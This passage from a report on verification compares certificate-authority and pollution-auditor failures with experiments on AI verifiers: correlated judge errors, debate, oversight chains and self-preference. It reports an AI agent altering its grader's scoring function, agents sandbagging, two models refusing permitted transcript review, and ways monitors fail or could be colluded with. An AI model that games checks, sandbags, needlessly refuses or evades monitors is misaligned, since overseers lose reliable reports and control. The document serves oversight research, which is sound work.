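Symantec's certificates did not show which partner had checked the applicant, so browser makers had to reject all of them, not only CrossCert's. Doing so immediately would have broken millions of sites, so Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave sites time to move to a new system that other companies would run. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, Chrome 65 rejected certificates that the old system had issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66 rejected those from before June 2016, which were the riskiest, and Chrome 70 rejected the rest in late 2018. By then, Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

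Browser makers removed DigiNotar within days, but took more than a year and a half after Ayer's report to remove Symantec. During that time, browsers kept accepting certificates from an authority that their makers had decided not to trust. So the threat of removal is weakest against the largest authorities, whose mistakes can affect the most people. A browser maker that acts alone also risks losing users, because they will see error messages that don't appear in other browsers.

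The 2024 Entrust case was about how a certificate authority responds to its own mistakes. When an authority issues a certificate that breaks the rules, it has to revoke the certificate within 24 hours or five days, depending on the problem. Rowley, writing for DigiCert, a competitor of Entrust, notes that Entrust missed these deadlines. Many of its errors were technical and unlikely to harm anyone, and quick revocation would have inconvenienced its customers. But an authority that delays revocation to spare its customers over a trivial error might do the same over a serious one.

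In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting new Entrust certificates later that year, because of a pattern of failures and broken promises to improve. Mozilla soon made a similar decision. Websites could keep using their existing Entrust certificates until they expired. In 2025 Entrust sold the business that issued these certificates to another authority, Sectigo. Google announced the same penalty that year for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and NetLock of Hungary.

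This milder penalty works because of the public logs. Chrome uses the logs' timestamps, not the date Entrust wrote on a certificate, to decide whether the certificate is new. WoSign had put false dates on certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method. An authority can no longer do this unless the logs' timestamps are also false.

Certificate authorities still make mistakes regularly, but the kinds of mistakes have changed. In 141 incident reports from January and February 2026, most problems came from gaps in automated checks or from inaccurate disclosures, and few involved recklessness or weak cryptography.

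### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013). Gujarat required heavily polluting factories to submit an annual report from a private environmental auditor. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

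Working with the state's pollution regulator, the researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two roughly equal groups. Plants in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of these plants soon after the audit. In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

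The researchers compared audit reports with independent measurements in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors therefore passed nearly nine in ten of the plants that broke this limit. Many of their readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that they made the numbers up instead of measuring badly. Across all pollutants, 29% of their readings falsely showed that a plant was within the limit.

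Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. Auditors who worked for both groups of plants at the same time reported more honestly for plants in the new system than for those that paid them directly. The difference therefore came from the arrangement, not the auditors' character. Plants in the new system also reduced their emissions by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most reason to fear a penalty.

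The auditors' incentives can be written as a simple inequality. Let $f$ be what an auditor gains by keeping a client happy, $q$ the chance that somebody exposes a false report, and $L$ what the auditor loses if that happens. A false pass is worth the risk when

$$f > qL.$$

Under the old system $q$ was close to zero, so even a small $f$ was enough to make a false report worthwhile. Random assignment reduces $f$ because a pleased client cannot hire the auditor again. Repeat measurements raise $q$. If engineers recheck a fifth of all audits and always detect a false report, a dishonest auditor has to gain more than 20% of what they stand to lose for the false report to be worthwhile.

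The researchers introduced most of these changes together, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. Two years may also be too short for plants to find ways of bribing the assigned auditors or the engineers who check them. But the researchers chose at random which plants got the new arrangement, so the results are hard to explain by anything else. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment of auditors for its audit scheme in 2015 because of these results.

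### Outside auditors for AI companies

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). They also agreed to form internal safety teams. The agreement puts into practice voluntary commitments that the companies had signed in September.

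Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The first auditors may therefore have to agree with the companies they are auditing on what to check. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, as the word "hire" suggests, the auditors will also have much the same incentives as auditors did under Gujarat's old system. They may still report honestly, since a large auditing firm has a reputation to protect and many people will be watching. But needing the regulator's approval to work did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

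AI auditing could copy the remedies for this fairly easily. Companies could pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign auditors from an approved list. A second team could repeat a random sample of the work without seeing the first team's results. But only a few organisations have the skills to examine the most advanced AI models, so even a public body that assigned auditors at random would have few to choose from. Some auditors may also hope for consulting work or jobs at the companies they inspect. Independent groups such as METR already review some AI companies' claims about risk, but they depend on the companies for access.

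Repeating an audit is harder with AI than with pollution. Everyone in Gujarat agreed on what to measure and on the legal limit, and an engineer could put an instrument in the same chimney a few days later. No such measurement exists for whether an AI model is safe. An AI model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a chimney cannot do. And a company can update its model the week after the audit, which makes the report out of date.

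Auditors could still recheck many specific facts, such as who can copy a model's files, whether the company tested the version it released, and whether its monitoring software was running on the days it claims. DigiNotar's auditors should have asked similar questions. A second team could check the answers independently, and any error it found would be clear evidence against the first team. On broader judgements about safety, a disagreement between two teams may show only that the question is difficult.

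Symantec's case is a reason to ask how much of the evidence an auditor has examined directly. An AI company may rely on outside testers, suppliers of data and computing power, and other AI models that check its work. An auditor could do as KPMG did with Symantec and confirm only that the company has received satisfactory reports from all of them.

A public register could also help, as the logs did for certificates. Companies could be required to record each model they release, each serious incident and each audit report, including a description of what the auditor did not examine. This would make it hard for them to deny later what they had said, or to show different reports to different people. A website's owner can recognise a false certificate because the owner knows which ones it requested, but outsiders who read an AI company's safety report usually have no such knowledge. The company's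 own staff are the most likely to spot a false statement, so a register would work much better if they could report errors without losing their jobs.

Penalizing these six companies would be difficult for the same reason it was with Symantec. So many businesses depend on them that no government could easily shut one down over a bad audit. The treatment of Entrust may be a better precedent. A regulator could let customers keep using a company's existing models but block new releases until the company fixed the problem. That would hurt the company without disrupting anyone else much.

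## Controlled experiments: how AI verifiers err

An AI verifier is much easier to test than an auditing firm, because nobody knows in advance what a perfect audit would have found. Researchers can give an AI verifier thousands of answers they already know to be right or wrong and count how many of each it passes. Most such experiments test one model checking one piece of work, or several models checking the same work in parallel. Only a few test a chain, in which each check depends on an earlier one.

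### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Two AI verifiers are more useful than one only if they tend to miss different faults. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on HELM, a public leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have produced a match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, the models matched 42% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 13% expected from random choice.

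Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, matched more often. But models from different companies can also make nearly all the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between them. If an overseer had chosen these two as verifiers because different companies sold them, the second would have added almost nothing to the first.

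More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they had different developers and designs. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Their measure adjusts for the agreement that accuracy alone produces. For example, two unrelated models that are each right on 90% of questions will both be right on 81% of them.

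The cause of the trend is unclear. Goel and colleagues found that question difficulty explained little of it. Faulty answer keys could explain some of it. When the official answer is wrong, accurate models tend to agree on the correct one, and the researchers count this as a shared mistake. This distorts the results more as models make fewer real mistakes. But faulty answer keys can't be the whole explanation, because Kim and colleagues saw the same trend in a task without an answer key. In that task, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared those ratings with their own.

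A verifier can pass a wrong answer because it makes the same mistake. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked another model's answer as correct if it matched the judge's. This method overrated models weaker than the judge, because shared mistakes counted as correct. It also underrated stronger models, because their right answers counted as mistakes whenever the judge was wrong. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants a weaker model to check a stronger one, but a real verifier can read the other model's reasoning and revise its own answer, which this method didn't allow.

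In a more realistic test by Goel and colleagues, nine judges graded 39 models' written answers to 8,707 questions without seeing the official answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate. The correlation between similarity and score, with accuracy held fixed, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was generally weaker for the larger judges.

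Eckhardt and Lee showed that hard questions alone will produce some shared mistakes. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these from mistakes with a common origin, such as overlapping training data. They estimated how often each of 18 models fails at a given level of difficulty, then counted how many more failures each pair shared than those rates predict. They gave easy questions extra weight, since two capable models should rarely fail an easy question together. Judges were more likely to be too generous to models with which they shared many excess failures. The correlation was about 0.5 on one set of questions and 0.45 on another, so shared excess failures are a useful warning sign but a poor predictor of a judge's generosity in any particular pair.

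All three studies found correlations in existing models. None made a model less similar to its judge to see whether the judge became stricter. Goel and colleagues note that nobody knows how to do this without making the model less capable.

### Panels of judges

Overseers often ask several AI judges and take the majority verdict. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families. For each of 1,000 questions, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

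In Kohli's experiment, a panel of nine AI judges deciding by majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Nine judges as accurate as these, but with independent errors, should have been right about 94% of the time. On two other sets of questions, the best member was more accurate than the panel (84.2% against 77.7%, and 91.2% against 88.7%). Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.39 between two judges' errors, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent ones. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges.

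Even a unanimous verdict was weaker evidence than it seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 9% of them. Independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong.

Kohli attributes only 7% of the panel's shortfall to some questions being harder than others. That figure is probably too low, because the calculation sorted questions into three levels by how much people disagreed about them, and a question that people find easy can still be hard for AI models. The answer counted as correct was also sometimes a matter of opinion. But people's errors on the same questions were less correlated than the AI judges' errors, and the panel did no better on a separate task, judging which of two chatbot replies was preferable. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025.

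Tests on legal questions gave similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Correlations between pairs of verifiers can also understate the chance that all of them miss the same fault. Suppose that verifiers A and B each miss half of all faults, independently. A third verifier, C, misses a fault whenever A and B both miss it or both catch it. Any two of the three are then independent, yet all three miss a quarter of the faults, rather than the eighth expected if all three were fully independent. If C instead misses a fault when exactly one of the others does, any two are still independent, but no fault gets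 past all three.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including several of the strongest available in mid-2026, all failed the same mathematics question. This happened on 5.2% of the questions, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The true rate is quite uncertain, because the 5.2% represents just 17 questions and would include any with a wrong official answer. Still, an overseer cannot work out how often a whole panel fails together by comparing its members two at a time, and has to test them all on the same cases.

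Asking for more verdicts sometimes helps. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) used published verdicts from eight AI judges on two sets of questions, and compared the verdict of one randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine verdicts, each from a randomly chosen judge. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of all wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Taking nine verdicts slightly raised the share of wrong answers that passed, from 51% to 53%, and made almost no difference to how often the final answer was right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, taking nine verdicts cut the share of wrong answers that passed by a quarter. With 64 candidate answers to choose from, the final answer was right 4.8 percentage points more often.

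A majority vote amplifies whatever most judges believe. Adding votes helps catch a wrong answer that most judges would reject, but makes the error more likely to pass if most would accept it. This may also explain the better results in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which describes gains from repeating an evaluation, scoring on a finer scale and splitting a judgement into separate criteria. These changes can remove random noise from a verdict, but repetition alone won't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

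Using a different type of judge does not guarantee different errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares ordinary language models with specialised decision models that score work against a list of criteria, and finds that they make mistakes in the same places. The overlap remained with each vendor's higher-tier model.

Overseers can partly correct for errors that AI judges share. Kuai and colleagues gave less weight to judges that shared unexpected failures with each other or with the model under review. This made the panel's verdicts 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote. Older weighting methods were less successful in Kohli's tests, recovering at most 11% of what the panel had lost through correlated errors. Both approaches need a set of cases with known answers, which an overseer could also use to find the best single judge.

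### Repeated attempts against an imperfect verifier

A weak model might eventually match a strong one if it can try again until a verifier accepts its work. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this with short programming problems. The verifier was the small set of tests that came with each problem. A much larger set of hidden tests showed whether the programs that passed were correct.

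Weaker models' passing programs were wrong more often, which limits what repeated attempts can achieve. If 80% of a weak model's passing programs are correct, then over many similar problems it will submit correct programs at most 80% of the time, however many attempts it gets. It therefore can't match a strong model that is right 85% of the time on its first attempt. For several models in the study, no number of attempts would have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models available.

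Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a benefit to each correct program and a penalty to each faulty program that passed. Extra attempts soon did more harm than good because they went mostly to the harder problems, where a program that passes is less likely to be correct. The best number of attempts was often fewer than ten, even if computation was free. When the penalty for a hidden bug was larger than the benefit of a correct program, the best number for some weak models was zero. The faulty programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones and followed the requested naming rules less closely.

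The models in that study are now old, but later work has found the same pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), Rao, Yu and colleagues asked human experts to recheck mathematical solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted. The experts rejected 28% of solutions to easy problems, where the model had needed two attempts to produce both a pass and a failure. They rejected 35% when it had needed three or four attempts, and 49% when it had needed five to eight. Two AI judges that rechecked the solutions found at most half as many errors as the experts. Measuring the verifier's error rate with those judges would have made the verifier look much more reliable than it was.

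Iyengar found that a stronger model's mistakes were harder to catch. The standard programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues' result, but Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that pass (the false acceptance rate), whereas Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of passing programs that are wrong.

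Both findings can be true at once. Suppose the weak model gets 10% of its programs right and the strong one gets 85% right. Out of 1,000 programs from the weak model, 100 good ones and about 14 bad ones pass, so 12% of those that pass are wrong. Out of 1,000 from the strong model, 850 good ones and about 47 bad ones pass, so 5% are wrong. The strong model's passing work is more reliable because it makes fewer mistakes, although each mistake is about twenty times as likely to pass. An overseer who tested the verifier only on a weak model's mistakes would therefore badly underestimate its false acceptance rate for a strong one.

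Adjusting the verifier's pass mark for each model can remove some of this effect. Iyengar examined 19 reward models, which give answers a score. With a fixed pass mark, 16 passed a larger share of the stronger model's wrong answers. When Iyengar reset the pass mark so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, only nine did, which is about what chance would give. This adjustment isn't possible with tests that only pass or fail a program.

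Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen if an AI model wrote them. *Verification Trap* (2026) examines cases where the model writing the tests misunderstands what the program should do. The verifier then often chooses a wrong program from 64 candidates when a correct one is available. More tests based on the same misunderstanding mostly repeat it. Increasing the number of tests from 5 to 30 made no difference on one set of problems and reduced such choices by only 2.6 percentage points on another.

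A strict verifier can also do harm when there is only one attempt to check. In Iyengar's data, an AI agent that repairs software fixed 32.5% of issues on its first attempt. Discarding the repairs that an AI verifier rejected reduced this to 25.1%, because some of them were good and there was nothing to replace them. With four or more attempts, a fairly strict setting became worthwhile. No fixed rule worked well across all of Iyengar's tasks, but measuring the model and the verifier together on a small set of labelled cases gave settings that performed within a percentage point of the best available.

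### Finding misbehaviour in transcripts

AI agents leave long records of what they did, and people cannot read them all. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) tested whether AI auditors can pick out the records that show misbehavior. The test used agent transcripts that human reviewers had labeled for METR, an independent evaluation group. Some of the agents had cheated on a task to get a better score (reward hacking), and others had hidden what they could do (sandbagging).

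Hall and Thompson repeated a similar test, run by METR in 2025, with newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. An auditor can catch more bad transcripts if it also flags more innocent ones, so its detection rate has to be read together with its false-positive rate. At a setting that flagged 5% of innocent transcripts, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging.

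One agent, OpenAI's o3, noticed that it shared some software with the program grading it and altered the function that calculated its score. It wrote in its reasoning that the grader would now accept everything it submitted. All the auditors flagged this transcript, but an agent that didn't write down its plan would have been harder to catch. In most of the sandbagging cases, someone had told the agent to sabotage its work and then removed those instructions from the transcript. Agents that sandbag without being told to may leave different traces.

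Because most transcripts are innocent, even a 5% false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose a company has 100,000 transcripts and 100 of them contain sandbagging. The auditor flags 80 of the 100, along with about 5,000 innocent ones. People would have to read more than 5,000 transcripts to find those 80, and would still miss 20. A stricter auditor would miss fewer but add thousands more false alarms. For this reason, Hall and Thompson do not think the auditors they tested are suitable where it is essential to catch nearly every case.

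They are more optimistic about using AI auditors to estimate how common misbehaviour is. With these error rates, if the auditor flags 8% of all transcripts, about 4% contain sandbagging, because $0.8 \times 4\% + 0.05 \times 96\% = 8\%$. This estimate doesn't require identifying those transcripts, but it is sensitive to the false alarm rate. If the auditor flags 7% of this company's innocent transcripts instead of 5%, the same 8% would mean only about 1.4% contain sandbagging. A rate measured on METR's collection may not apply to the company's own transcripts, so an overseer would need people to check a random sample of them.

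More capable models are not always more useful auditors. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to review the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspected that a different prompt would have persuaded them, but kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable.

### When a detailed record makes a verifier too suspicious

AI systems often submit an account of how they did a task along with the result. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Accuracy* that detailed accounts led some verifiers to reject good work. A confident account might also persuade a verifier to pass bad work.

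The researchers built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with good food, good service and low prices. The verifier sees the candidates, some extracts from reviews, and an assistant's recommendation, which either meets every requirement or breaks exactly one. When it breaks one, one of the extracts always reveals this. The researchers varied only the assistant's account of its work. Some verifiers saw no account, some a short summary, and some a detailed list of checks. In the longest version, the assistant also claimed to have double-checked a particular requirement, which was the broken one whenever the recommendation was bad.

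Five models made 4,551 usable judgements. They caught at least 99% of the bad recommendations whatever the account contained, even when it included an explicit false claim to have checked the broken requirement. They also nearly always named that requirement. But they rejected 39% of the good recommendations with no account and 60% with a detailed one. For one model, Qwen3-Next-80B, this share rose from 58% to 96% with the longest version. It barely changed for two Claude Opus models.

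In half of the trials, the extracts did not say which restaurant they described, and this was the stated reason for about 60% of the mistaken rejections in those trials. Adding the restaurant's name to each extract eliminated this reason and greatly reduced the number of good recommendations rejected. However, longer accounts still increased mistaken rejections in the same three models. In many of these rejections, the model treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

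Among 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, going from no account to a detailed one would catch seven more bad recommendations and reject 105 more good ones. This is worthwhile only if passing a bad recommendation does at least 15 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The extra rejections would also go back to people, whose time the verifier was supposed to save. Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence was almost the same when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one, so its confidence would not help anyone tell the good rejections from the bad.

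The experiment tested a single link in a chain of verifiers, used few tasks, and always gave the verifier the decisive evidence. A persuasive account might do more damage when the fault is hard to find. Each verifier in a chain usually receives a report from the one before it, and the style of that report could affect how strict the verifier is. An overseer should test a verifier with the kind of report it will receive in use.

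### Judging work that has no answer key

Verifiers are most useful for questions that people can't easily settle, and these are also the hardest to build tests for. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether AI models could judge proposals for AI safety research. For each pair of proposals, the models had to pick the one that experienced researchers preferred. To get consistent answers, the researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on final scores, and Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers said they held a strong preference.

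Claude Fable 5 agreed with the experts on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree on 77%. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reported a rerun with newer models. Two scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance.

With so few pairs, these scores are imprecise. Guessing by coin toss would match Fable 5's score about 4% of the time, and the difference between 60% and 50% is only about nine pairs. The rerun is therefore weak evidence that newer models are worse at this than older ones. The evidence that the models fall short of experts is much stronger, and there is no sign that greater general ability has closed the gap.

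The test also measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposal would turn out better. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks for correctly disagreeing with them. That seems unlikely to explain scores near chance, though, because such a model should still agree with the experts on the clearer cases.

In principle, voting could make up for weak judgement if AI judges made independent errors. If 13 such judges were each right 60% of the time, their majority vote would be right 77% of the time. But if their errors were as correlated as those in Kohli's panel, the 13 would be equivalent to fewer than three independent judges. An overseer should be cautious about letting AI models choose which safety research to pursue, even if the same models are excellent at checking code.

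### Debate with real judges

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two AI models that had read a long story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Human judges were right 60% of the time without help and 88% after a debate. AI judges were right 48% of the time without help and 76% after a debate.

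These are large gains, but the judges were at an unusual disadvantage because they were not allowed to read a story they could have understood. The debaters could also quote passages, and the software marked a quotation as genuine if it appeared in the story, so judges had recheckable evidence for some of the facts. The theory predicts that obfuscated arguments would cause trouble in a very different situation, where the argument is too difficult for the judge to follow even with all the evidence available.

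Kenton and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with weaker AI models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which only one model argues. They also did better with debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On tasks such as mathematics and logic, where everyone had the same information but the debaters were more capable, the comparison with judges answering alone gave mixed results. Those tasks are closer to the situation of an overseer who can't follow what an AI system has produced.

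Judges may also start with strong opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman and colleagues asked people, including some who were sceptical of mainstream views, to assess claims about COVID-19. Debate made their judgements about 10 percentage points more accurate than consultancy did. The gain was about five points for sceptics, compared with 15 for people with mainstream views. So debate reduced the effect of a judge's prior beliefs but didn't remove it.

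All these experiments examine only the link between the debaters and the judge. They also assign the debaters opposite sides, so they provide little evidence about what happens when both would prefer the judge to accept the same falsehood.

### Several layers of oversight

Goel and colleagues tested one step of recursive oversight at small scale by training models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on answers from models with 1 to 3 billion. The smaller models had already been trained for the tasks and averaged about 79%, while the larger ones started at 75%. After training on those answers, the larger models outperformed the smaller ones, reaching about 82%.

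The larger models gained most when their mistakes had differed from their teachers'. If capable models increasingly make the same mistakes, this kind of training may become less useful as people come to depend on it more. The experiment used 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks with known answers. It covered only one step, so it doesn't show whether the improvement would continue over several.

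*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Engels and colleagues, considers a whole chain of checks. It treats each check as a game between a verifier, called the Guard, and a system that tries to deceive it, called the Houdini. The researchers use chess's Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. A 400-point lead means about ten wins for every loss.

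"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" starts with each model's general rating, which comes from a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. It then has models play one another in four games and calculates separate ratings for guarding and for deceiving. In one game, the deceiving model, called Houdini, hides a back door in a program, and the guarding model, called Guard, has to find it. The other games are a debate, the party game Mafia, and a simulated conflict called Wargames.

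Next, for each role, they fit a curve showing how skill depends on general ability. Each curve is flat for models too weak to play properly, rises as models improve, and flattens again when further ability no longer helps. They use the curves to estimate how well a Guard of one strength would do against a Houdini of another.

The last step is to put the checks in a series. A trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one. If that check succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted one and checks the next model. Dividing a large gap in ability into smaller ones makes each check easier, but it also adds checks that can fail.

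A simplified version shows the tradeoff. Let $\delta$ be the gap in rating at each step, and let $a$ be the verifier's advantage when the two models are equally strong, which is positive if catching a deception is easier than carrying one out. A check then succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\delta - a)/400}}.$$

If every check has to succeed and the checks are independent, the whole chain succeeds with the product of these probabilities. For a total gap of 400 points, this gives:

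| Chance that a verifier catches an equally strong system | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ($a = 0$) | 9% | 6% | 3% |
| 91% ($a = 400$) | 50% | 58% | 56% |
| 99% ($a = 800$) | 91% | 94% | 94% |

Extra steps help only when the verifier already has a large advantage, and even then the benefit is small and soon disappears. When the two sides are evenly matched, extra steps make things worse. Making each check easier is therefore much more valuable than adding more checks.

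Engels and colleagues used their fitted curves to estimate the chance of success at a gap of 400 points. It was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for hidden back doors and 9.4% for Wargames. The chances were lower still for stronger systems.

These percentages apply to games and depend on curves fitted to models available in early 2025. A developer might raise the chance of success by giving the Guard better tools, running several different checks at each level, or keeping a model that had passed under further supervision. But the calculation treats each model's rating as fixed, and a system trained against a particular verifier might deceive it more often than its rating would predict. The estimates are most useful for comparing kinds of oversight. They suggest that debate would work much better than searching code for hidden faults when the Guard is less capable than the system it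 checks.

A verifier may also check more or less carefully as it gains experience with the system. *Trust Between AI Agents* tests this with a cooperative game in which four agents each solve part of a password. An agent can pay a coin to check another's part. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, and if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random. Three agents are copies of the model under test, and the fourth follows a script that makes it reliable or unreliable.

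When the scripted agent was always right, the four more capable models soon checked far less. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 4.9 checks per game to 1.3. Two smaller models changed much less. If the scripted agent began to fail after several good games, Opus went back up to about 2.5 checks per game, half as many as it made with no history. Two failures in a row made the Claude models much more suspicious of the agent that failed than two failures spread far apart did.

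Checking less was often sensible in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which kept checking a partner that had never been wrong, did worst whenever that partner had failures to deal with, mainly because it waited too long to submit a password. But checking less would also help a system that behaved well only until its verifier became less careful. In a chain, several verifiers could each become less careful because the one before had always been right. A false acceptance rate measured when a verifier first starts checking a system may therefore be too low after a long run of good results, so an overseer should keep inserting known faults to see whether the verifier still catches them.

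## Controlled experiments: do AI verifiers favour or collude with the systems they check?

Suppose an AI model writes a program with a security hole, and a second copy of the model reviews the program and passes it. The reviewer may have missed the hole because it has the same blind spots as the author. It may have been too lenient because the code looks like its own. Or it may have noticed the hole and kept quiet because both copies had something to gain. The overseer sees the same verdict in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy. A warning about favouritism might help a reviewer that favours code like its own, but would do nothing for one that can't see the hole or one that is lying.

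### Three explanations for one verdict

An overseer can narrow down the explanation by changing the test and seeing how the reviewer responds:

| What the reviewer sees | Shared blind spot | Preference for its own output | Collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same hole in an unrelated model's program | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| A copy's poem and an equally good one by another model | No preference | Prefers the copy's | No preference |
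| A copy's program with an obvious fault that serves no shared goal | Catches it | Judges it too kindly | Catches it |

These are only tendencies, and one reviewer can have all three problems. Collusion is the hardest to establish, because a colluding reviewer has a reason to behave well whenever it suspects a test. The best evidence would be a sign in its written reasoning or internal activity that it had recognised the fault before passing the program.

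### Do models prefer their own work?

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng gave early evidence of favouritism. They found that GPT-4 could often tell its own text from text by people or other models, and tended to score its own text higher. When they trained models to recognise their own text better, the models' preference for it grew.

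A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, not because the model is biased. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI answers to medical questions, therefore compares the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank a panel of other models gives it. The models still favoured themselves, even after corrections for the order of the answers and for how generous each judge was overall. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgements, yet Qwen ranked them higher than the panel did. Hiding the names of the models that wrote the answers didn't reduce the bias, which was, if anything, about 8% smaller when judges could see the names.

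The judges must therefore have been responding to something in the text. They may have favoured familiar text, because a model's own writing contains the words that the model rates most probable. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using judges that marked work against a list of criteria. A score of 1 meant that a judge treated its own output like anyone else's. If familiarity explained all of the bias, the score should have fallen to 1 when they compared only texts that were about equally familiar to the judge. Among the most familiar texts, it was still 1.48 for programming tasks, though only 1.03 for medical ones. Each judge also guessed which outputs were its own. On programming tasks, the score was 1.88 for the outputs that a judge recognised and lower for those it did not.

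Using a related model as the judge may not prevent favouritism. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) covers judges that handle images as well as text. In nine of 12 pairings of different models built on Qwen, the judge favoured the other model's output.

AI verifiers may also undervalue human work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, but they preferred their own output to better human work. This could be favouritism, or the models may be poor at judging research, as they were when they compared safety proposals.

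The models may also favour AI-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-examines an earlier experiment on this preference and finds no detectable extra preference for a model's own text. If the same was true of Epoch's models, an AI judge from another company would probably have had the same bias, and only human judges would have corrected it.

### When a model reviews what it has just done

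A coding assistant often writes a change and then, in the same conversation, checks whether the change is safe. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in this situation by presenting the same action either as something the model had just done or as material from a user in a new conversation. Models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

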